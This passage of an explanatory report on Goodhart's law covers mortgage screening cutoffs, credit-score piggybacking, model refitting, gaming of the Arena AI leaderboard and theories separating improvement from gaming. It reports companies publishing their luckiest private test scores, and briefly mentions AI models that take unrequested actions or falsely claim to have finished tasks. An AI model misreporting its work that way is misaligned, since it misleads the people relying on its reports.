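| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Too large for them | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Too large for them | 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

*Percentage points*

Defaults jumped at both cutoffs, while the share sold barely changed. The steps in lending also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had nearly stopped. Bubb and Kaufman repeated the original method on loans that lenders had kept and found that defaults jumped by 6.5 points at 620, which by the original reasoning would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

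Keys and his co-authors replied that private investors bought in a separate market from the government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that pooling the two markets had hidden the jump in private sales. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18 per cent of the loans small enough for the companies to buy had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Larger loans could be sold only to private investors, and the share of them sold rose by only two percentage points, from a base of about 81 per cent.

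In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and kept loans and again found an effect for subprime low-documentation loans, which they attributed to the share sold and how quickly lenders could sell. Bubb and Kaufman had found that selling times at a credit score of 620 differed by almost nothing among the smaller loans and by about three weeks among the larger ones, too little to explain the defaults. The published version of their paper, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), still concludes that the cutoffs can't be used to determine how securitisation affects lenders' checking.

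I think Bubb and Kaufman are right about the cutoff. Lenders had their own instructions to treat scores of 619 and 621 differently, so a jump in defaults at 620 couldn't show that selling the loans was the cause. Securitisation may still have contributed, but the case for that now depends more on the comparison over time, which is complicated by house prices. Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers less just above 620 than just below it, and that more of the loans above it failed. Around the cutoff, the score ranked borrowers in the wrong order because lenders also used it to decide how closely to check them.

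### Renting a stranger's credit history

Borrowers can also raise a credit score without becoming less likely to default. Rajan and colleagues tested whether this explained their model's errors. A temporarily raised score should drop soon after the loan is made, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whose defaults the model predicted best.

One method that does work is to join somebody else's account. In the US, a credit card holder can add an *authorised user*, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's entire history then appears on the new user's credit record, including the years before they joined. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, describe companies that began selling authorised-user status in 2007. In this practice, called *piggybacking*, a customer pays to join a stranger's old, well-kept account and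 receives neither the card nor the account number.

The loophole comes from a rule meant to help married women get credit. In the 1970s, many couldn't because lenders had reported the couple's accounts in the husband's name only. Federal rules now require lenders to count a spouse's account on which the applicant is an authorised user. But the records don't show which authorised users are spouses, so lenders may have to count all such accounts.

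Avery and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, built a scoring model from about 300,000 real credit records and simulated adding an old account with a good payment history. The score gains could be large, particularly for people with few accounts or a short history, probably because one old account changes their averages more. If someone's only card is six months old, adding a ten-year-old account raises the average age of their accounts from 0.5 to 5.25 years. For someone with 20 accounts averaging eight years, the same addition raises the average only to 8.1.

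Ignoring all authorised-user accounts would stop the trick. In the study, doing so changed scores little overall but made the model slightly worse at predicting who would repay. More than a third of the people the model could score had at least one such account, and most had presumably joined a relative's card, which provides some information about them. FICO's makers gave these accounts less weight instead of ignoring them.

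The study noted in 2010 that the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, had not acted against the sellers. The FTC later accused BoostMyScore, a Denver firm, of breaking several laws and making unsupported claims about higher scores.

### What refitting can restore

A lender that suspects borrowers of inflating their data can wait to see who repays and fit the model again. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, work out when this succeeds. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of repayment depends on one number, *x*:

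chance of repayment = *a* + *b* × *x*

If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.25 and every borrower adds 0.2 to *x* before reporting it, someone with a true value of 1 reports 1.2. The old formula then predicts an 80 per cent chance of repayment, but the true chance is 75 per cent. Refitting changes the formula to 0.45 + 0.25 × (reported *x*), which gives 75 per cent. The lower constant exactly cancels the inflation for every borrower, so the lender loses no accuracy, although all the borrowers have put effort into inflating their numbers.

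Suppose that only half of the borrowers, chosen at random, inflate their figures, and that true values are spread evenly. A reported 1.2 may come from an honest borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying or from an inflated 1.0 with a 75 per cent chance. The refitted formula gives both borrowers a 77.5 per cent chance. This is right on average, so a check of total defaults would find nothing wrong, but the honest borrower pays too much interest and the other too little. Further refitting can't help, because the two files look the same.

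As with AI-written cover letters, credit scores lose information because some people gain more than others from inflating them. Gamba and Hennesy show that a lender may do best by giving the score more weight than it deserves, so that every borrower finds it worthwhile to inflate it and differences in how much they inflate it disappear. This works only if each borrower can add the same fixed amount and the score predicts repayment well.

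The losses in the numerical examples are tiny. In the linear version, manipulation adds less than 0.0001 to the average squared error, compared with an unavoidable error of roughly 0.2 from not knowing who will repay. But these examples limit how much borrowers can inflate their data and how much that inflation varies between borrowers. The effect of purchased account histories varies much more, since only some people buy them and the same account helps a newcomer far more than someone with 20 cards.

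Refitting is similarly limited when lenders stop interviewing applicants. A model refitted on enough recent loans would predict that 12 of 100 applicants with identical files will default, and investors could set a price that covers the losses. But they would still charge all 100 the same rate, including the six whom lenders would have rejected after an interview.

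## Leaderboards that rank AI models

Buyers of AI models have no single outcome to judge them by, as lenders do with repayment, because whether an answer is good depends on the question and the reader. Many buyers therefore look at public leaderboards. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which ranks models by its visitors' votes. The target is a model that people find useful for their own tasks, the proxy is the Arena rating, and the subjects are the companies that build the models.

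### How votes become a rating

A visitor types any request and gets answers from two models without seeing their names, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that sports rankings also use:

chance that *A* beats *B* = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of *B* − rating of *A*)/400))

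Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91 per cent. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models don't have to be compared directly, because their results against common opponents place them on the same scale.

The top models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58 per cent of the time. Under the rating formula, that is a lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place if the models are evenly spaced. Even so, consumers, investors and the AI companies themselves treat a high place as credible evidence of quality, so a company has good reason to want a few extra points.

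### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of those models less often than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see how each one did, and publish only the score of the version they released. It counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs between January and March 2025. The count relied on asking each version who had made it, a method that TechCrunch noted isn't foolproof.

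Picking the best of 27 scores would inflate the result even if all 27 versions were identical, because each score is the true rating plus some luck in the votes, and the company picks the luckiest. If the luck follows a normal curve, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true rating.

If a version wins about half of 1,000 votes, its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50 per cent, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points.

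| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

At 3 points per place, 22 points would move a model up about seven places near the top.

In its reply to the study, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It objected to a much larger figure of 100 points, saying the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in the simulation that produced it. The paper is also inconsistent about that simulation. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions and another about 50 for 20, although the gain should grow with the number of versions.

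Arena also argued that testing helps companies find their best model, as a good benchmark should. That is partly right, because versions differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 versions and the luck in their scores each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The best score will then be about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead is real, by the discount formula in the first section. The company has found a version that voters like better than the average one, but the score overstates that version's true rating by about 15 points.

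Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of a Cohere model that answers questions about images. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the better of two scores. Readers who looked only at the ranking also missed those margins, since Arena did not allow ties when Hays and colleagues wrote. In another test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

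### Who gets the data

A company also learns from the requests that voters send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 per cent. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, but most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". The study put models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data in a separate group, which received 29.7 per cent. Together, the two groups received 38.6 per cent.

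Some of the imbalance came from Arena's policy of showing the best models more often, and some came from private testing, because each extra version collects more requests. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka.

Past requests help a company prepare for future ones because some requests recur. About 7 per cent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

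| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain the paper's abstract gives as 112 per cent. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the answers, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. Arena-Hard scores closely track Arena's ranking across models, but a model trained on this data might score better with the judge than with human voters.

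Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the benefit was specific to Arena. The scores don't really settle that, because practice at open-ended conversation is unlikely to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. Open-ended requests from outside Arena would have been a better test.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every test result permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena did neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test multiple versions, subject to capacity, and only they receive the results. Arena also gives them conversation data from those tests. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, after the study found 205 that had quietly stopped appearing in votes.

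Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to mark a model's score as preliminary if the company tested it anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. New votes help because the company didn't use them to choose which model to release. If luck added 22 points to a version's score in its first 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points. Leaving out the old votes would remove it completely.

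Hays and colleagues propose a rule for a related problem, in which a company openly enters near-identical models in the hope that one scores well by chance. Each company would have to rank its own models. If the votes contradicted that order, the models in the wrong order would all get the lowest of their scores. A company with two identical copies can't know which will do better, so half the time it keeps the higher score and half the time both copies get the lower one. On average, it does no better than with a single entry. The proposal assumes that every entry is public, so Arena would have to extend it to cover private tests.

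### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

After users complained, Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the requests and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media post in that article put it in 32nd place.

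Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's headline, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, is harsher than the article, which notes that Arena had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta said it was trying out different versions.

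The episode combined two easily confused practices, tuning a model to voters' taste and disclosing results selectively. Tuning changes the product, so if Meta had released the chat version, its users would have received the same kind of answers that voters had liked. This is improvement if people still prefer those answers in daily use, and gaming without deception if the emoticons only win quick votes. Selective disclosure, such as publishing the luckiest of 27 scores or advertising a model with another model's score, changes only what the public hears about the product.

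New votes on the released model can show whether a gain came from tuning or from choosing which score to disclose, because only a gain from tuning would persist. Picking the luckiest of 27 versions would explain a drop of perhaps seven places, so most of Maverick's fall must have come from ranking a different model from the one released. Arena now allows a company to list a score shortly before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and it removes the model if they turn out to differ.

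Outsiders can also try to move a ranking by cheating. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used old Arena data to simulate dishonest votes, slanted requests and added entries, which raised some models by up to 45 places.

### Taking length and formatting out of the score

Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In 2024, Arena introduced *style control*, which estimates how much of a model's rating comes from such features. It adds them to the formula that predicts each vote:

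log-odds that *A* wins = (strength of *A* − strength of *B*) + *β* × (difference in length) + …

with further terms for the formatting. The same model writes long answers to some requests and short ones to others, so a computer can estimate *β* from how its results change with length. Arena then ranks the models by the strengths that remain.

For example, suppose one model beats another in 60 per cent of votes, a lead of 70 points, and usually writes much longer answers. If answers that much longer win 55 per cent of votes between equally strong models, the extra length is worth 35 points. Style control would subtract these points and leave a lead of 35, so the first model should win 55 per cent of votes when the answers are equally long.

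Style control adjusts only for the features Arena measures. A flattering or confident tone would still count in a model's favour unless Arena measured it too. Style control can also overcorrect, since an answer may be longer because it covers something the other one left out.

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports one vote on ten models in which the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it. Ten models are too few to tell whether the adjustment missed most of the advantage of length or the better models wrote more thorough answers.

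### Arena as a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells detailed analyses of its visitors' votes to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch. In October 2026, investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures invested $200 million in the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

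Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, just as the agencies that rated mortgage securities were paid by the issuers. Its published rules give paying customers no advantage in the ratings, and it has released its ranking code and part of its data so that others can check the ratings. But customers learn more about what voters like from the analyses it sells, which makes it easier to tune models to win votes.

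Arena has also started to measure behavior a voter may not notice. Its new alignment ranking covers unrequested actions, facts credited to the wrong source and false claims of finishing a task, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models led the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A model that falsely reports success could do well in a quick vote, so this ranking may detect behavior that the main one rewards.

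### Whether the rank predicts usefulness

Votes broadly agree with other tests, which is the best evidence that they carry real information, though exams sometimes agree more closely. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of typical work requests, found that its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with Arena's and above 0.9 with two difficult academic tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The votes in *RSI Arena* had a correlation of 0.73 with overall progress on benchmarks but only 0.10 and −0.30 with two mathematics competitions. With ten models, neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero.

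*DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two benchmarks for web research agents ranked models in roughly the opposite order to Arena's voters. The comparison covered very few models, and the disagreement may be due to flaws in the benchmarks rather than in the voters' judgments.

All of these studies compare votes with benchmarks, which are also proxies. None followed people using the models in their jobs. The *TRUEBench* comparison is from 2025, several generations of models ago. There are anecdotes about everyday use. The Decoder, for example, reported that one researcher found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for it when Arena ranked the model much lower.

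Separate theoretical work suggests that rankings could affect which models companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan, who find that ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while weighted win rates can encourage them to specialise.

An average ranking also doesn't show how much voters disagree. *SlopBench* (2026) describes a study by Garbacea and colleagues, who calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena voters. The average correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 using Elo. Each person casts few votes, so much of this mismatch could be noise, and the gap between the two figures suggests that neither is reliable.

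The difference between first and 20th place means little to a buyer, because the 20th-ranked model won 42 per cent of the votes when matched against the first. Price, or the results of a blind comparison on 50 of the buyer's own tasks, could easily matter more.

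## When raising a score is improvement, honest gaming or cheating

A company that tunes an AI model to voters' taste and an official who falsifies poverty records both raise a score, but few people would judge them the same way. The seven systems differ in who raised the score, whether anybody lied and who was harmed.

| System | Proxy | Target | Who optimises | Does the subject deceive? | Information lost | Who paid | How people noticed |
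|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in résumés | Match with the job advert | Capable employee | Applicants | Yes | Whether the match comes from the visible résumé | Honest rivals, if the trick works | Comparing the page with the file |
| AI-written applications | Tailoring of the letter | Capable worker | Applicants with chatbots | Usually not | The effort behind the letter | Able workers | Tailoring stopped predicting good work |
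| Web search | Words, links, a model's judgement | Useful page | Page owners | Sometimes | Independent opinions of other sites | Searchers and honest sites | Repeated searches, reporters' tests |
| Social feeds | Predicted engagement | Posts people find worthwhile | The platform, then authors | Rarely | Whether people wanted what they looked at | Users | Surveys and publishers' complaints |
| Poverty scores | Score from household answers | Need for help | Officials and households | Some households do | Which families are poor | The public budget | A step in the scores at 47 |
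| Mortgages | Predicted chance of default | Borrower who repays | Mostly lenders | Not necessarily | What lenders learn from interviews | Investors | More defaults than predicted |
| AI leaderboards | Arena rating | Model that is useful to buyers | AI companies | Sometimes, by omission | How much of a score is luck | Buyers and rival companies | Researchers' tests, users' complaints |

How deceptive a tactic is tells us little about how much damage it does. Hidden text is the clearest case of deception in the table, but only about 1 per cent of résumés contain it, and nobody has shown that it wins real interviews. Cover letters and mortgage models could both fail without anyone lying. The exception is Colombia, where false answers changed the scores of perhaps three million people.

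In three cases, much of the pressure came from someone other than the person being scored. Facebook chose its own weights, Colombian officials changed other people's answers, and US lenders stopped asking questions. Penalties for users, families or borrowers would not have targeted any of these actions.

A bad proxy doesn't always hurt the people who rely on it. It hurt mortgage investors, but employers were slightly better off in the simulated job market without cover letters.

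People discovered most of the failures from information outside the score, such as loan defaults, ratings of finished jobs or users' survey answers, although in Colombia the scores alone were enough to detect the problem.

Knowing whether a subject lied doesn't help to tell honest gaming from improvement, which is often the harder distinction.

### A student who can study or cheat

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can get people to put effort into improvement. Their example is a student with limited time and a teacher who sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

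Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the marks count equally, ten hours of studying adds 20 points to the grade, while ten hours of cheating and copying adds only 15, however the student divides the time. If the test counts for 80 per cent, studying still adds 20, but ten hours of cheating adds 24. With these numbers, studying raises the grade most as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

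The teacher can find suitable weights whenever

(test points from studying / test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying / homework points from copying) ≥ 1

with all points measured per hour. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. Each fraction is the time it takes to match an hour of studying on that mark by cheating or copying. If studying added only 1 point an hour to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would do the same job, and the student would have 20 minutes left to raise the marks further. No weights can make studying worthwhile in that case.

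Kleinberg and Raghavan consider grading rules in which higher marks never lower the grade. They prove that if any such rule can induce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too, so a more elaborate rule wouldn't help. How much time the student has and how quickly the returns to effort diminish affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

The teacher can still make the shortcuts less effective. Suppose studying adds 1 point an hour to each mark, and stricter supervision cuts the gain from cheating to 1 point an hour. The sum rises to 1 + 1/3, and studying raises the grade fastest if homework counts for less than a third of it.

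With a single mark, the condition is much harder to meet, because studying must raise that mark at least as fast as cheating does. This is a reason to score several things that all improve with quality. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in on a review site, but better food brings in both good reviews and check-ins. But adding measures doesn't help if one shortcut raises them all. A chatbot can make a cover letter clearer, more detailed and more relevant in a single step, so an employer gains little by grading those qualities separately.

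A scoring rule can also encourage behavior that harms the people being scored. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks's concern about software that predicts the risk of child neglect partly from a family's use of public services. Families may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high risk score, which deceives nobody but may leave their children worse off.

### The same action in two different worlds

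A teacher knows that studying produces learning and cheating doesn't, but operators of algorithmic systems are often less sure which actions produce real improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source projects, which publish their code for others to use and change. Contributions and skill are correlated in the company's data. An applicant who contributes more to get the job is improving if contributing builds skill, but gaming if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more. The company's records could look the same in either case.

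Miller and colleagues measure the improvement a rule causes as the average change in the target after people respond to it. Any rise in that average is enough for the rule to pass, so it could pass even if one applicant in ten learned something and the other nine only padded their records.

There is a proof that designing rules that bring about improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a method could find such a rule whenever one existed and would otherwise report failure. Now suppose it is applied to a problem in which applicants can freely change their open-source contributions but nothing else. The method will find a rule that raises skill if contributing builds skill and report failure if it doesn't, so its result answers a causal question that past records generally can't settle. The proof assumes that when one thing causes another, people can always change the first in some way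 that improves the second.

An operator can still run an experiment to learn whether an activity that raises a score also improves the skill the score is meant to measure. A company could pay a randomly chosen half of its trainees to contribute to open-source projects and test everyone's skill a year later. Guessing is riskier because incentives that sound sensible can fail. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctual employees isn't a good way to raise productivity.

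Scoring only things that cause the target is neither necessary nor sufficient to encourage improvement. A coding test reflects skill without creating it, yet if practising is the easiest way to do better on the test, applicants will practise. The operator therefore needs to know how hard each action is for people as well as what it causes.

Operators often lack this knowledge, and Shrivastava and colleagues try to avoid sorting the data into causes and mere signals. They assume that the observed link between data and outcomes still holds after people change their data. Under this assumption, if 70 per cent of applicants with 100 contributions are skilled, an applicant who goes from 10 contributions to 100 also has a 70 per cent chance of being skilled. The operator can then estimate the effects of a rule from ordinary records.

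But this is a strong causal assumption, and Goodhart's law is largely about what happens when it fails. In their model, each person who responds changes only the feature that raises the score most for the effort required. In practice, the assumption may well be least plausible for that feature, such as a list of skills that takes a minute to paste. Shrivastava and colleagues consider a related assumption, that better data mean better outcomes, especially justified when the features are real skills or credentials rather than mere signals, but an operator still has to know which features are which.

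The people being scored can also be wrong about causes. Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their actions. They may work hard at the wrong thing, like the applicants who hid their emotions because they thought software would score them higher for it.

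### Several tests instead of one

An operator who can't tell learning from faking may be able to make faking take more effort over time. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) model a series of levels, each with a harder test and a greater reward than the last. People who pass move up, those who fail move down, and those with unclear results stay where they are. Real skill carries over to the next test, though some of it fades, while faked skill doesn't carry over.

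Suppose four tests require 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and that gaining a point of real skill takes 3 units of effort while faking one takes 2. On the first test alone, faking takes less effort. Over all four tests, however, someone who fakes everything must fake 10 points, which takes 20 units, while someone who learns keeps the skill from one test to the next and needs only 4 points, which takes 12. If a tenth of the skill fades between tests, learning takes 13.8 units, still much less than faking.

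The series of tests has to be well chosen, because Huang and colleagues note that some series favour gaming and let completely unqualified people reach very high levels. The approach is also of little use for one-off decisions, such as hiring a freelancer for a $100 job.

They mainly compare people who never game with people who never improve, but many people do some of both. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies rules for classifying such people accurately while rewarding improvement and penalising gaming.

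### Who draws the line

Causal evidence can show that an action left the target unchanged, but not that the action was wrong. Search engine consultants face the question of which actions are wrong every day, because clients pay them to raise a page's ranking without getting it penalised. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among consultants in the UK.

In 2011, The New York Times reported that many irrelevant pages were linking to the website of J.C. Penney, a US department store chain. The links had raised the site in Google's results before the Christmas shopping season. Google then lowered its ranking substantially. Ziewitz argues that such scandals encourage people to divide users simply into good and bad, while most search consultants work in between and must keep judging what is acceptable. He calls this "ethical work". Kozlowska asks, for instance,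 whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them isn't, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a large retailer.

The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* compares search consultants to lobbyists, doping doctors and college application tutors, and describes the line between optimisation and manipulation as "ever-shifting". It shifts partly because the operator draws it. Honest gaming uses permitted means, and Google decides what it permits, although its policy can't change whether a statement is a lie. Renting out part of a respected website was honest gaming until Google banned it in March 2024 and adversarial gaming afterwards, even though the rented pages were no better or worse for searchers than before.

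In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a change in behaviour that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality the algorithm is supposed to measure. This covers both honest and dishonest methods, and they don't treat gaming as wrong in itself. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, so it can increase their autonomy. But it often makes decisions less accurate, takes time and money, and favours those who are more willing or able to do it. Bambauer and Zarsky deliberately don't rank these values.

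US law doesn't rank them consistently either. Labour, credit and insurance laws often make gaming easier by requiring transparency, limiting what an operator may collect, and banning the use of certain traits that people can't change. Those traits would be hard to game, but using them can be unfair. Tax and criminal law more often make gaming harder, for example by requiring people to disclose the truth. A law can also remove the reason to game. The Affordable Care Act stopped US health insurers from basing prices on existing illnesses, so applicants can no longer get a lower price by hiding one, but healthier customers subsidise sicker ones.

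Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, count gaming as socially harmful only if it makes the proxy less informative about the operator's real goal, so that decisions get worse or the operator has to do more screening. For that to happen, the proxy must be loosely tied to the goal, changing the proxy must be worth the trouble for the person being scored, and that person must not deserve the better result.

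By this test, even a lie can be harmless. Suppose a parole board wants to keep violent people in prison, but its software predicts rearrest for any offence. If a nonviolent prisoner hides a drug addiction, gets a lower risk score and goes free, the lie has corrected an error in the software. Cofone and Strandburg think the harmlessness is even clearer when job applicants change their names to avoid racial bias.

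However, a violent prisoner can tell the same lie. We can apply the test to an act once we know the truth, but the board can't allow lies only from people who deserve release. The board would do better to predict violent offences, although these are rarer and therefore harder to predict.

Cofone and Strandburg also expected false data to matter little in practice, because operators can use verified records or third-party data. They thought complex algorithms would be hard to game because people would have to coordinate changes to many features. Both points hold for some systems, but Colombian officials controlled the records themselves, and a chatbot can now change dozens of features of an application in seconds.

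### When the operator is the problem

The definitions of gaming and improvement take the operator's target as given. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) argue that the operator may also act strategically, and they add society as a third party with its own interest in the result.

Laufer and colleagues argue that gaming may be justified when an operator hasn't designed the rules in good faith. Their main example is golf. Some US law schools offer lessons, often aimed at women, because lawyers make useful contacts on the course. In a deliberately exaggerated version, an elite firm invites applicants to play a round because it wants people from wealthy families. A capable graduate from a poorer family takes lessons and gets the job. She has gamed the firm's test, since she doesn't have the background it was looking for, but the public has gained a good lawyer who might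 otherwise not have reached that position.

The operator of a scoring system and the people it scores can also both benefit at someone else's expense. When universities give nearly everyone high grades, students are happy and teachers get better reviews, but it becomes harder to tell from the grades who did well. Similarly, mortgage lenders and weak borrowers both wanted the loan to go through, and investors would bear any loss.

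Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adding society to the model doesn't settle what society wants. Almost anyone who fails a test can call it unfair. The law student has a stronger case than most because golf has little to do with legal work and the firm uses it to exclude people by class.

### Stricter tests and unequal costs

Defences against gaming can be unfair even when the operator's target is legitimate. In the earlier example, where the true standard was 0.6, a cutoff of 0.85 forced many qualified people to inflate their scores, and doing so may be harder for some than for others.

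Suppose acceptance is again worth 1, and that raising a score costs 4 per unit for one group and 10 for another. People in the first group can then afford to add up to 0.25, and people in the second only 0.1. The ideal cutoff is 0.85 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. If the operator must use one cutoff, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the first group makes up 60 per cent of applicants, the results are as follows:

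| | Cutoff at 0.7 | Cutoff at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| First group (cost of 4) | Accepts unqualified people from 0.45 up | No mistakes |
| Second group (cost of 10) | No mistakes | Rejects qualified people from 0.6 to just under 0.75 |
| Share of all applicants misjudged | 9% | 6% |

An operator who cares only about accuracy will choose 0.85. All the remaining mistakes then fall on the second group, and the operator turns away more than a third of its qualified members. The overall accuracy figure does not show how the mistakes are split between the groups.

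Two 2019 papers study such effects in general. According to Laufer and colleagues, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that classification can worsen inequality when people have different budgets for changing their data. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, by Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, treats the effort people must make to meet a rule as a burden on society that the operator should keep low. Drawing on both papers, Miller and colleagues warn that defences which treat every change as gaming can be too conservative.

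Other defences can be just as uneven, as newcomers find when employers replace cover letters with work records.

### Penalties, better proxies and better incentives

Penalties make the most sense for deception, because the operator can check a claim against the facts. An employer can compare the text in a résumé file with what is visible on the page, and a welfare office can check whether a family owns a fridge. The check has to be accurate, and the penalty has to fall on whoever is responsible, which may be a résumé service that added hidden text or an official who changed a Colombian family's answers without its knowledge. When lenders stop asking questions, punishing borrowers won't help, but making lenders keep part of each loan would give them a reason to ask again.

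Improvement calls for rules that make it pay, such as the balanced grades in the student's case.

Honest gaming calls for a better proxy. The robust rule in the Kenyan experiment gave less weight to text messages, which people could easily change, and Google eventually began ignoring most bad links. Neither step required judging anyone's motives.

Punishing honest gaming fails because it involves no lie or broken rule for the operator to detect, only an action that people who are improving also take. If a score counts the books in a home, a parent who reads to a child and a parent who stores unread books in the attic can both raise it by buying books, so a penalty for buying books would punish both parents.

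The operator can ban the action, but then it has to enforce the ban. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't reliably recognise AI-written proposals, so if they had banned them, the workers who obeyed would have sent plainer letters and looked worse than those who ignored the ban.

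## Randomised decisions and hidden rules

An operator that can't sensibly punish honest gaming can still make it less rewarding. People gain most from raising a score when they know what score they need and can count on the result once they reach it. The operator can make the result uncertain by deciding partly by chance, or hide the required score by keeping the rule secret.

### A chance of acceptance instead of a cutoff

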